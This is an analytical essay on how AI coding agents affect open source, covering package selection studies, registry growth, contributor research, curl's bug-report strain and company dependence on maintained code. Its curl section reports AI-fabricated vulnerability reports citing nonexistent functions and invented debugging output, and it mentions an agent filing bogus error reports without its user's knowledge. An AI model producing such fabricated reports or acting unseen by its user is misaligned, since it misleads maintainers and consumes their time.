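Hackaday, a news site for hardware and software hobbyists, wrote that vibe coding makes it much harder to start an open-source project. According to its account of the paper by Koren and colleagues, AI replaces the organic selection of libraries with "whatever was most prevalent in the LLM's training data". A new library barely appears in that data, so agents would not choose it, however good it was.

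The January manuscript doesn't argue that biased package selection by AI agents hurts new projects. In its model, new projects suffer because the reward per user falls, though in the short run AI makes them easier to start. The introduction says that an agent can select packages, but in the model users pick packages themselves, by quality and personal fit, before deciding whether to use an agent. Koren and colleagues mention training only when they describe the assistant as "trained on the software's documentation and codebase", and they assume this of every package. The abstract of the February discussion paper doesn't mention biased selection either.

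Both arguments can be true, but they have different consequences. The invented example from the baseline model had 1,000 users worth $1 each and a sharing cost of $10, which supported 50 released packages. If 700 of these users switch to agents that install only long-established packages, and every user still brings in $1, new packages compete for the other 300 users and only 15 are worth releasing. The paper's long-run theorem also gives 15, but in that case the $700 disappears, while in this one it goes to the maintainers of old packages. Paying maintainers for each use would solve the problem in the paper but would not help new packages that agents never install.

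Agents might instead favour the best packages more strongly than people do. In the model, this would mean a higher σ, the exponent that links a package's quality to its number of users. If σ rose from 1.5 to 2.4 for everyone, the top tenth of released packages would have 63 percent of users instead of 32 percent. Developers would release 20 packages instead of 50, even if they still received the full reward per user. But if a project still cost $2 to build, they would start 400 projects instead of 250, because sharing costs would take up less of the total reward and an outstanding package would earn more. If agents favoured old or famous packages instead, developers would have less incentive both to start projects and to release them.

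### What models and agents choose

Studies find that models prefer well-known libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist and colleagues had eight language models write code. The models often used popular libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical calculations in Python, when the task didn't require them. In the worst cases, nearly half of their uses of these libraries were unnecessary. For high-performance projects, where Python was not the best language, the models still chose it 58 percent of the time and never chose Rust, a faster language.

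Those models answered from what they had learned in training. An agent in 2026 can also search the web and read its project's files, so it can find a package newer than its training data. Amplifying, a research firm that studies how coding agents choose developer tools, gave Claude Code open-ended tasks in real projects without naming any tool. According to BestHub's *How Claude Code's AI Recommendations Are Reshaping Developer Tool Choices*, a second-hand summary, Claude Code chose the payment service Stripe 91.4 percent of the time, the automated testing service GitHub Actions 93.8 percent, and the interface component collection shadcn/ui 90.1 percent. These percentages presumably apply within each category of tool.

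Agents' choices are very concentrated, but Stripe and GitHub Actions are commercial services that would be dominant anyway. shadcn/ui is open source and dates only from 2023, so its success is some evidence against the idea that agents lock in whatever was popular before they existed. It doesn't prove that a project starting in 2026 could do the same, since shadcn/ui had time to become well known among people before agents began making many of the choices.

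A fair test would compare agents with people. One Hackaday reader pointed out that someone choosing a library without AI would probably take whatever Google ranked highest, which also favors popular libraries. Tailwind allows a rough comparison, since 51 percent of respondents in the 2025 survey cited earlier used it, while Koren says that AI models recommend it for almost every website. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many respondents will have been maintaining older sites, while the models were choosing for new ones. Even so, agents seem to choose Tailwind more often than developers do.

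Amplifying's other results suggest that quality and training data are not the only influences. It asked Kimi, GLM and Claude the same questions about developer tools in English and Chinese, and reports that the choices differed by language. A library's quality doesn't depend on the language of the question, although a Chinese developer may have good reasons to want a different hosting service. Amplifying also found that OpenAI's agent Dots publishes apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of using outside services. A company that controls an agent can steer users towards its own products, regardless of what was common in the training data.

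Agents may also install nothing and write the code themselves. Amplifying has tracked which tasks Claude Fable solves with custom code, and the protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned study of how an agent's configuration affects this choice. Chris Benson, the host of Practical AI, asked Koren whether a capable agent would still need libraries. Koren thought it possible that programmers would eventually need only a few core libraries, which would have to be very well maintained. An agent can replace a twenty-line date-formatting function much more easily than a database, so small packages would then lose usage as well as attention, a harm that neither Hackaday nor the January paper describes.

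### The experiment with 100 websites

The fullest account of the later experiment by Koren's group, whose results are still preliminary, is the one Koren gave on Practical AI.

The researchers took a representative sample of 100 very popular websites, such as banks, car dealerships and online shops. For each one they wrote a product requirements document, which describes what a site must do and how well it must perform. They used an AI model to check that the documents named no technology or brand. Then they asked seven models, released by different companies at different times, to build each site from scratch. The only technical instruction was to install dependencies through npm.

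The researchers stopped each build once the model had requested its packages, so they collected 700 package lists but no finished websites. Some packages, like Tailwind, appeared on nearly every list. The models' choices differed more for features that only some sites need, such as a calendar, a chat box or a map.

The researchers used the public release dates of AI models to work out when the models began to recommend a package and for how many of the 100 sites. They compared this with the package's weekly npm downloads and GitHub stars in 2025, treating stars as a measure of human attention. For each additional site for which the models recommended a package, its downloads rose by 3 to 5 million a week, or roughly 3 to 5 percent for a typical package. The effect on stars was zero or negative.

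Together, these figures imply that a typical package in the analysis had about 100 million downloads a week. Very few packages are that popular. Wathan reported a similar figure for Tailwind in September 2026, 110 million weekly installations. The result therefore applies to some of the most used packages in the world and can't show how a package with 500 downloads fares when no model recommends it.

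The increase also cannot be the same for every additional site. If each site added 3 million weekly downloads, a package recommended for all 100 sites would gain 300 million a week. Tailwind is recommended for nearly all of them, but its total weekly downloads are only about a third of that. The percentages may hold over a wider range than the absolute numbers do.

### Can release dates identify cause?

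The researchers controlled what the models were asked, so the lists are good evidence of which packages these models recommend when the user states no preference. The link between recommendations and downloads is observational, because nobody randomly assigned which packages a new model would recommend.

A model learns from code and discussion written before its release. If a package was becoming popular in 2024, a model released in 2025 is more likely to recommend it, but the package's downloads would probably have kept rising without that model. The researchers would then see more recommendations followed by more downloads, although the earlier growth in popularity caused both. This problem is worse if Hackaday is right about training data, because recommendations would then follow popularity especially closely.

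The results for stars count against the simplest form of this explanation. If people were discovering packages they liked, stars should have risen along with downloads, but the researchers found no increase in stars. A rise in agent use fits both results, because agents install packages without starring them.

Ordinary ageing also produces rising downloads and fewer new stars. An account can star a project only once, and people tend to do so when it is new and exciting. Downloads can keep growing for years afterwards, as other software comes to depend on the package and automated systems reinstall it every day. If models tend to recommend mature packages, those packages would show this pattern even if agents had no effect on downloads or stars. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare recommended packages with others of the same age and popularity that the models did not recommend.

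They could also look at the months before each release. If a package's downloads were already growing just as fast before a model began to recommend it, the recommendation didn't cause the growth. Packages that a newer model stopped recommending would be an even better test. If recommendations increase downloads, downloads of those packages should grow more slowly as users move to the newer model, and neither ageing nor rising popularity would explain a slowdown that began then. Koren didn't say on the podcast whether the group had made any of these comparisons.

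Seven models also provide only seven release dates, however many packages are in the data. Other events in the same weeks that affected some packages more than others, such as a new version of a popular framework, could distort the estimates. Release dates also only approximate when programmers start using a model, since some switch on the first day and others keep using the old one for months.

Despite these problems, the recommendations very likely have some effect, because agents install what they recommend and each installation is a download. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

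### What stars measure

Starring a project takes little effort, but a person normally has to visit its GitHub page to do it, so a star usually means that someone looked at the project at least briefly. Many people use a package for years without starring it, while others star projects as bookmarks and never use them.

People can also buy GitHub stars. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) bought stars for a random selection of GitHub projects containing recently created Python packages, to test whether an attacker could make malicious software look trustworthy. The extra stars had no detectable effect on downloads. In a second field experiment, the researchers inflated packages' download counts instead and again found no clear effect.

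The projects that received stars were chosen at random, so a package's earlier popularity can't explain this result, though it might explain the findings of the study of AI recommendations. The purchases were too small to show what ten thousand extra stars would do, and a slight effect could have gone unnoticed. But at this scale, developers don't seem to adopt a new package just because strangers have starred it.

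One objection to the 2026 paper's model was that popular packages might attract more users because they are already popular. The experiments give some reason to doubt that this happens for new packages, at least through visible counts. They also suggest that a drop in stars won't by itself reduce a package's use.

Experiments with bought stars don't test whether stars follow attention, a link that Koren's group relies on, because researchers can buy stars for a package without changing how many people care about it. A fall in genuine stars could still mean that fewer people notice a package. It wouldn't show how much reward the maintainer had lost, because employers and consulting clients don't set pay by star count. To measure that loss, researchers would need data on documentation visits, sponsorship payments or job offers, which few projects publish.

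Search data give some independent support. Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, reports that Google searches for date pickers (the small calendars in which users select a day) for React, a popular framework for building web interfaces, fell by about 80 percent between 2024 and 2026. Downloads of the package react-datepicker grew throughout that period, and faster in 2026. Staltz concludes that developers no longer compare packages themselves and instead let AI choose. But some developers probably now ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, and a person who asks a chatbot to compare three date pickers is still taking part in the choice.

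### A flood of new packages

People have published far more new packages in 2026, although one might expect fewer if agents install only famous ones and maintainers earn less from each user.

Staltz works for Socket, a security vendor that copies and scans the packages on npm and other registries. Its database contains about 40,000 new npm packages for each month from June 2025 to January 2026. The number then rose steadily to about 100,000 a month by May. To exclude fake and dead packages, Staltz also did a second count of only those with at least 100 downloads a week. That count grew from about 1,000 new packages a month in 2016 to 3,000 in mid-2025, and then passed 10,000 in 2026.

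The filtered count exaggerates the change. It groups packages by the month they were created but seems to filter them by their current downloads. It therefore leaves out a package from 2016 that was popular for five years and then fell out of use, while a package from April 2026 has had no time to fall out of use. A hundred downloads a week is also easy to reach on a registry where companies such as Socket automatically copy every package. Staltz acknowledges that some developers may have inflated the popularity of their own new packages. The unfiltered count doesn't depend on whether packages stay in use, and it still rose two and a half times in a few months.

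Staltz used punctuation to check whether AI was responsible for the increase. About 5 percent of new packages used to have a long dash in the README, the file that introduces a project, and by May 2026 more than 30 percent did. If people were still publishing 40,000 packages a month and using the dash as rarely as before, a little under half of the additional 60,000 would contain it. This is good evidence that AI wrote many of the READMEs, but weaker evidence that it wrote the code, since a programmer can write a package by hand and let an AI model describe it.

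Other registries have also grown, which makes it less likely that the surge in new packages is limited to npm. Malo and colleagues counted new packages on PyPI, the Python registry, and crates.io, the Rust registry.

| Registry | Yearly growth before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io | 39% | 19% | 123% |

The last period starts in February 2025 because Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code that month. The rate has since increased enormously on crates.io, but on PyPI it has only returned to about its level before ChatGPT. It also rose on the Ruby and PHP registries.

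Malo and colleagues tried to exclude packages that developers abandoned right after releasing them. On PyPI they kept only projects with a second release within 90 days, and on crates.io only packages with more than one version. The acceleration remained after this filtering, and also when they moved the starting date by up to six months. However, the best-fitting date differed between registries, which makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to a single event such as the arrival of Claude Code. They warn that spam and changes in registries' policies could have contributed.

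Socket sells automated package-scanning tools, and Staltz ends by calling such scanning a baseline requirement, so the company benefits if readers believe there are now too many packages to manage. Snyk, another security vendor, has claimed that models suggest neglected packages, which would help new projects if it happened often. Staltz says that agents mostly choose better packages than people would, but gives no measurements. The lists from the 100-website experiment could help test these claims, because they show how many different packages the models chose and how popular each one already was.

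### Which predictions the data test

The predictions of the paper's short-run and long-run theorems differ, and the next table compares them with the evidence so far. The figure for public repositories comes from Malo and colleagues.

| | Short run | Long run | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects built | Rise | Fall | New public repositories on GitHub up 67% in a year |
| Packages released | No change | Fall | New npm packages per month up about 150% since January |
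| Average quality | Rises | Falls | No direct measure |
| Reward per user | No change (assumed) | Falls (assumed) | Stars flat or falling as downloads rise, for very popular packages |

The growth in projects fits the short-run theorem. The growth in packages fits neither theorem if publishing on npm counts as releasing. A lower cost of sharing would explain the difference, because the number of releases in the model is proportional to the reward per user divided by that cost. For releases to rise from 3,000 to 10,000 a month, the cost would have to fall by 70 percent if the reward were unchanged, or by 85 percent if the reward had halved. An agent that writes the documentation and publishes the package with one command could plausibly reduce the initial work by that much, but not the maintenance that follows.

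These figures are rates of publication, whereas the model concerns the packages available to users in a single period. Developers could publish three times as many packages each month while the number of usable ones fell, if they abandoned most of the new packages and maintainers gave up old ones.

It is also possible that many of the new authors never wanted an audience. Someone who asks an agent for a small tool and lets it publish the result has spent perhaps an hour and may be content with no users. The free-entry condition, under which people start projects only if the expected reward justifies the effort, still applies to them, but the effort is so small that a lower reward hardly matters. A lower reward matters much more to someone deciding whether to spend two years on a new database.

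The long-run theorem therefore hasn't been properly tested. The stars in Koren's experiment give only indirect evidence about its assumption that use through agents brings less reward, and no evidence about its conclusion that fewer packages will be available. The app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied don't test that conclusion either, because they offer apps for people to install on their phones, not packages for programmers to build on.

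A better test would count the new packages that other software comes to rely on and that still have an active maintainer a year later. In the data that Koren and colleagues used, developers had published about 840,000 JavaScript repositories on npm, but only about 393,000 projects had ever been a dependency of another. A fall in this count as more people worked through agents would support the long-run theorem, even if the total number of packages on npm kept growing.

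## Bug reports, pull requests and contributors since coding agents arrived

Open-source projects also need people who do more than install or star a package, and on GitHub they mostly take part through issues and pull requests. An issue is a public entry in which someone reports a bug, asks a question or requests a feature. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. Koren and colleagues expect people who use packages through agents to stop reporting bugs and dealing with maintainers, so such participation should decline as agents spread.

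### Contributors in projects that adopt agents

In *Augmentation with Dilution*, Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026) followed 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026 to see how the mix of people involved in a project changes after it adopts an AI coding agent. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in projects that adopted an agent with changes over the same period in projects that had not. As an invented example, suppose newcomers' share of participation falls from 30 to 24 percent in a project with an agent, and from 30 to 27.7 percent in comparable projects without one. The share would probably have fallen by 2.3 points anyway, so the researchers would attribute only the other 3.7 points to the agent.

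The design is "staggered" because projects adopted agents at different times. Simple versions of the method can then give wrong estimates, because they compare late adopters with early adopters that agents are still affecting. Zhang and colleagues used an estimator by the econometricians Sun and Abraham, which calculates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted at the same time and then averages the results.

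*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) applies a similar design to the AI code editor Cursor. It used configuration files to identify 807 projects that had adopted Cursor and matched them with 1,380 that never did but had similar activity and numbers of contributors. Matching can't rule out that something else changed when a project adopted AI. If maintainers turn to agents when human contributors are already leaving, the estimates will wrongly count those departures as an effect of the agents.

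Zhang and colleagues report four main effects.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting an agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of human contributors | +0.014 | 0.224 |
| Density of human contributors | −0.019 | 0.002 |
| Newcomers' share of participation | −3.7 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Depth of code review | +5.3% | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if agents made no difference. The number of human contributors didn't change detectably. Their density fell because agents' own pull requests increased the total, so people accounted for a smaller share of it. The effects vary with a project's size, age and programming language.

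Newcomers' share could have fallen because fewer newcomers came or because agents and established contributors did more. The second explanation fits the timing better, since the share dropped immediately after adoption and then stayed level. If newcomers had felt unwelcome, their share would probably have fallen gradually.

*Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the fear that agents would take over the easy tasks on which beginners learn and make code harder to read. It compared 603 adopting projects that had a genuine period before adoption with matched projects. It found no significant fall in the number of newcomers arriving, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before. Code became more complex, by about 11 percent on one measure for Python, but the number of newcomers didn't decline even where it had. The two studies are consistent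 if about as many newcomers arrive as before and agents do much of the additional work.

Xu and colleagues found 1,888 adopters but left about two thirds out of their main analysis because these lacked such a period. Their result therefore concerns established projects, and agents are more common in young ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found adoption in a sample of new GitHub projects to be more than twice as high as in the same team's earlier study.

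Engagement can also fall while the number of contributors stays stable. Somebody who has an agent write and submit a pull request still counts as a human contributor, even if they have never read the project's code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that over 67.5 percent of pull requests co-authored with AI came from people with no prior ownership of the code, which roughly means they hadn't worked on it before. Maintainers merged such pull requests faster than others and gave little feedback, so the newcomers may have had little contact with the project.

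That finding seems to conflict with the deeper reviews in Zhang and colleagues' data, which they interpret as work moving from writing code to checking it. Both could be true if maintainers approve small AI-assisted changes with little review and spend longer on large ones. Few people also seem to do the checking. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests and found that, most often, one developer both reviewed and edited the agent's work.

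### From AI chats to project activity

Some developers save their chats with AI assistants in their project's public repository. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), Fang, Zhang and colleagues collected 13,360 of these chats and compared each project's activity before and after its first recorded chat. The main comparison covers 608 projects, most of them young and run by one person.

The average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, although the median stayed at one. The pattern didn't hold when Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 114 older and larger projects, where the share of contributors who were active fell from 88 to 74 percent. They warn that the rise in the main group may be due to the kind of projects in it. New projects often gain a second contributor in their first year with or without AI, and the study has no comparison group to show how often.

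Issues changed more than contributors did, falling from 30 to 19 percent of all issues and pull requests opened. The average time to resolve an issue rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days. Programmers with an AI assistant may find it as easy to propose a fix as to describe the bug, which would replace discussion of the problem with finished code for someone to check. But issues were already rare in these projects, and statistical models that accounted for existing trends showed no reliable change in the number of issues opened.

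Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers. Of the 25 who replied, 80 percent agreed that AI made them more comfortable making a first contribution to a project. The respondents also expected other people's AI-generated code to need more maintenance than their own. The sample is tiny, but both answers are consistent with contributions becoming easier to make but not easier to review.

### The project's developers and the package's users

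None of these studies tests the mechanism in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source", which concerns adoption of agents by a package's users. The studies measure what happens when a project's own developers adopt agents. Either can happen without the other. For example, a maintainer who writes every line by hand can still lose contact with users who have switched to Claude Code.

A difference-in-differences design would tend to miss the effect the paper predicts. If users everywhere switch to agents at about the same time, projects with and without agents of their own lose bug reporters equally, so the comparison gives an estimated effect of zero. The stable number of contributors is therefore good evidence that a project's own agents don't drive people away, but it doesn't show whether participation has fallen across all projects.

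The package lists from Koren's 100-website experiment could help test the paper's mechanism. Researchers could compare recommended packages with similar ones that the models didn't recommend, counting how many people open issues or contribute for the first time, relative to downloads.

Among 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen registries, the share of commits with an explicit sign of AI involvement, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Of the repositories active in July, 15 percent had at least one such commit, up from 2 percent. Counting undeclared use would raise these figures. The figures don't measure how much agents use a package, since one with no AI-assisted commits could still get nearly all of its downloads from agents.

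### curl and the false security reports

Some maintainers have the opposite problem from the one the paper describes. They hear from far more people than before, and much of this contact takes up their time without any reward.

The best-documented case is the data-transfer tool curl. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security holes. According to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, the programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. More than 15 percent of the reports once described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent as people sent in reports that AI had made up.

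These reports looked professional. One example in the slides of Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described a flaw in a function that doesn't exist in curl and included output from a debugging session that never took place. The maintainers tried several defences before giving up on the bounty. LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, reports that Stenberg added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat.

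curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. It also moved security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub's tools didn't suit the work. It still pays no rewards.

The false reports then largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the confirmed share had returned to about 15 to 16 percent and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. These figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025 and 70 to 80 percent more reports that were not vulnerabilities, although many of those described ordinary bugs. Nearly all reporters now seemed to be using AI. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Django and other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same thing.

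Ending payment for reports may have discouraged the people who sent invented ones. But AI models also became much better at finding bugs in the same months, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Accurate reports can take more work to handle than false ones. A maintainer can dismiss a report on finding that the function it names doesn't exist, but a plausible report takes hours or days to assess, and several people often find the same flaw with the same tools. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the title's advice because the reports are "typically accurate and correct" and ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

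The maintainers stopped handling vulnerability reports for July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. They used the time to review waiting pull requests, fill gaps in the documentation and return to neglected parts of the code. This is unusually direct evidence that the reports had been displacing other work.

The relief didn't last, and in a weekly letter of 24 October Stenberg described about ten new reports a day. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that, from 26 October, the curl project asked people to post less serious vulnerabilities as public issues so that outsiders could help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix is released, but the maintainers accepted that risk because they were close to exhaustion.

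In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. But in September, a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. That report made users safer, so not all of this contact is of low value.

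### Projects that stopped accepting outside code

curl had been largely spared bad pull requests when the bounty ended, but in the autumn of 2026 AI-assisted ones increased steeply. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents have produced. curl now lets each person have only two pull requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to explain themselves briefly "in your own human voice".

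tldraw, which makes software for building digital whiteboards, went further in January 2026 and began automatically closing every pull request from outside contributors, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. Its code remained public. In February, tldraw also suggested moving its tests into a private repository, because an agent could use them to rebuild the product. Bleasel writes that tldraw's founder, Steve Ruiz, later said this had been mostly a joke, and that the tests were not moved. According to Bleasel, a growing number of maintainers no longer accept any pull requests.

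Refusing outside pull requests makes economic sense if writing code has become easy. A good pull request used to save the maintainer days of work. If the maintainer's own agent can now produce the same change in minutes, an outsider's version saves very little time, and somebody still has to check it.

The Ghostty project, which makes a program for typing commands to a computer, tried to filter contributors instead. In August 2025 its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, required people to disclose any AI use in their pull requests. The project replaced this rule with a zero-tolerance policy in January 2026, and in February Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that lets people take part in a project once somebody has vouched for them.

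Requiring contributors to be vouched for protects maintainers' time but makes it harder for strangers, including good programmers, to contribute. Lerner and Tirole's argument about careers depends on unknown programmers being able to prove their ability in public. Vouching makes that harder, and so does AI, because a well-written pull request is no longer much evidence that its author can program. This weakens the career reward for contributors even if every user still reads the documentation. The paper's model doesn't include this effect.

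In February 2026, GitHub was considering a "kill switch" that would let projects turn off pull requests. By May it had introduced new policies and features against low-quality AI contributions, according to Mims (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*. Asking contributors to behave better may not be enough, because they may not know what their agents are doing. Mims reports that Mario Zechner, who created the coding agent Pi, had just banned a programmer whose agent kept filing bogus error reports without the programmer's knowledge.

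### Cal.com's reason for closing its source

Unlike tldraw, the appointment-scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing the code of its main product in April 2026. It kept a smaller version open under the MIT licence, without features such as team scheduling. Cal.com argued that AI vulnerability scanners make publishing code "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault", as quoted by Bleasel. Discourse, which makes forum software, disagreed a few days later and kept its code open.

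curl's experience gives both sides some support. AI tools do find holes in public code, including serious ones in a project that experts have checked for decades. But many of the people running these tools report what they find, and a company that hides its code loses their help while keeping the holes.

Cal.com also had a commercial reason to close its source code, though this may not have influenced the decision. Bleasel had long cited Cal.com as an open alternative to an established product, and considers such companies the most exposed to competitors who use an agent to rebuild their software. Neither reason involves fewer people visiting a website or more people sending bad pull requests. Cal.com's decision is therefore weak evidence for the paper's mechanism, even though the paper predicts the same result, less open-source software.

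### Higher costs or lower rewards

In the model, vibe coding does its main damage by lowering π, the reward per user. Sorting through reports and pull requests instead raises τ, the sharing cost, which reduces releases. Tailwind's loss of customers is evidence of a lower π, though competition from AI explains part of it. The strain on curl, tldraw and Ghostty is evidence of a higher τ. Stenberg attributes curl's strain to the volume of reports, and support contracts still pay for some of its maintainers to work full time.

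Most people who send curl security reports are also not the paper's mediated users. They deliberately use an AI tool to look for flaws in curl's code, whereas someone whose agent installs curl has no reason to write to Stenberg. The same technology is behind both trends, but either could continue without the other.

τ is the same for every package in the model, but a package that nobody has heard of attracts few bounty hunters. If unwanted contact grows with a project's number of users, it works more like a deduction from π. The difference is large, because a 1 percent fall in π reduces the number of projects people start by ten times as much as a 1 percent rise in τ. Fame isn't the whole explanation, however. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty ended show reports to curl rising sharply while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which are also famous and also paid bounties, stayed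 flat or fell slightly.

The extra work might be temporary. curl's maintainers now run AI tools on their own code, and each bug they fix is one fewer for outsiders to report. But Stenberg sees no end to the reports, because curl's options have almost infinitely many combinations and AI models keep trying new ones, including many that no real program would use.

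## What companies that rely on open source stand to lose

When a maintainer abandons a project, its users keep running the code, and many of them are companies that never dealt with the maintainer. Their potential losses depend on how much open source they use, what it would cost to replace, and whether anyone else will repair it.

### How much open source companies use

Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 98 percent contained open-source components. The average application contained 1,180 components, up from 911 a year earlier. In a typical codebase, 64 percent of the components were indirect dependencies, brought in by other packages.

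Black Duck sells tools that look for open-source components, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Its sample also isn't random, because customers often order these audits when they are about to buy a company. The 98 percent is still believable, since hardly anyone now writes a large program without open source. The average of 1,180 components may overstate the typical count. The mean number of files per codebase is nearly four times the median, so a few very large codebases probably raise the component average too.

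Black Duck also reports that 93 percent of the codebases contained a component with no development activity in the past two years. That share can be high even when few components are inactive. If only one component in 440 were inactive, an application with 1,180 randomly chosen components would have a 93 percent chance of containing one. Some small packages are also inactive because they are finished and rarely need changes. The previous year's figure was 91 percent, so the audits give little sign that maintainers were abandoning projects faster, but the audits ended before the steep rise in agent use in 2026.

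### What it would cost to do without it

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Koren and colleagues cite this study as evidence that open source is worth far more than it costs to produce.

The estimate draws on two datasets. According to The Decoder, one lists the open-source code inside companies' products and the other lists the code on their websites. Hoffmann and co-authors first used a standard formula for programming effort to estimate the cost of writing each widely used package once, which came to $4.15 billion in total. They then multiplied each package's cost by the number of companies using it, as if every company had to write its own copy, and got $8.8 trillion. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion brings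 that to $12.2 trillion, roughly three and a half times as much.

The $8.8 trillion is about 2,100 times the $4.15 billion. Because of how the study calculates value, this ratio is the average number of companies using a package, with packages that are more expensive to develop counting for more. It doesn't measure how much those companies benefit.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if open source disappeared, companies wouldn't each rewrite everything, because someone would write a replacement once and sell it to all of them. The estimate for this case, in an appendix to the study, is only $177 million, which would raise companies' software spending by about 0.005 percent.

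Whitacre is right that reaching $8.8 trillion requires assuming an absurd amount of duplicated work, but $177 million is too low to be the whole cost, because it is less than a twentieth of the $4.15 billion it would take to write the packages once. Sellers who recovered that $4.15 billion would add about 0.1 percent to one year's software spending, and sellers without close competitors could charge far more. The extra cost could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 250 percent of a year's spending, which is too wide a range to be much use for planning.

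A study for the European Commission estimated that open source adds €65 to €95 billion a year to the European Union's GDP, according to Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to look after packages its customers use.

None of these figures is a forecast of what vibe coding could cost companies. The Harvard study is based on a scenario in which open source vanishes, but a package that loses its maintainer stays online and keeps working for a while.

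### From a lost maintainer to an unrepaired flaw

Many maintainers had little reward to lose even before coding agents. In mid-2024 Tidelift surveyed more than 400 of them and found that 60 percent were unpaid (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). The same share had quit or considered quitting, according to *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*. Their reasons included loss of interest (51 percent), burnout (44 percent) and too little pay (38 percent, up from 32 percent in the previous survey), according to Sonar.

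These answers support the idea that maintainers are more likely to stop when the reward is lower, although pay is only one of several reasons. Some may have lost interest because nobody seemed to notice their work, which would fit the 2026 paper well, but the published reasons don't show whether it was that or ordinary boredom.

When a maintainer stops, the package keeps working at first, but security holes found later may go unfixed. An unfixed hole remains in every program that includes the package, directly or through another package. A company that relies on the package can fix the code itself, switch to an alternative or accept the risk.

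Ingress NGINX went through most of these steps. It directs incoming internet traffic to programs running on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing software across many computers. About half of cloud native environments (roughly, systems built for such infrastructure) relied on it, according to research by the monitoring company Datadog cited in Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026). For years, one or two people developed it after work and at weekends.

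In 2024 the Ingress NGINX maintainers announced that they would wind the project down and build a replacement. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) explains that even this announcement brought in no more help, and that the replacement never matured. Kubernetes announced the retirement in November 2025, and the last release came out in March 2026.

Some companies needed more time. Heinan Cabouly, who leads an infrastructure team at a medical device company, told Beth Pariseau of TechTarget that switching from Ingress Nginx would take about nine months under the rules for medical devices (*CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk*). Cabouly's team had noticed the retirement late, during a routine upgrade. Other people in the industry told Pariseau that such cases were rare and that many companies had already switched.

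The first serious test came in May, when the security company depthfirst and F5, which develops NGINX, disclosed a flaw in the NGINX web server. An attacker could use it to crash servers with certain configurations and, under some conditions, to run code on them. Openwall (2026) lists two new NGINX versions that fix it. But Ingress NGINX includes its own copy of the vulnerable code, and the retired project would not release an update. HeroDevs' *CVE-2026-42945* (2026) makes this point, but it also advertises a paid, supported version of Ingress NGINX, so HeroDevs had a reason to stress the danger. The problem is still real, because a fix in one project doesn't reach copies of its code elsewhere unless somebody applies it there.

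The aftermath also bears on the dispute about the value of open source. HeroDevs was selling one maintained version to many companies, much as Whitacre would expect, and the security company Chainguard maintains another as open source. But companies that switched each had to do their own migration, which is closer to the duplicated work that Hoffmann and co-authors assumed.

The retirement of Ingress NGINX is good evidence that companies suffer when maintainers stop, but it is no evidence that vibe coding makes them stop, because AI didn't cause the retirement. The project had been short of maintainers for years before coding agents existed. Kubernetes also blames the project's design, which let operators insert their own NGINX commands. Users valued this feature, but it later turned out to be a serious security weakness. Kubernetes wrote that by 2026 nobody could have kept the project going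 to an acceptable standard, even with more resources.

### Dependencies that an agent picks

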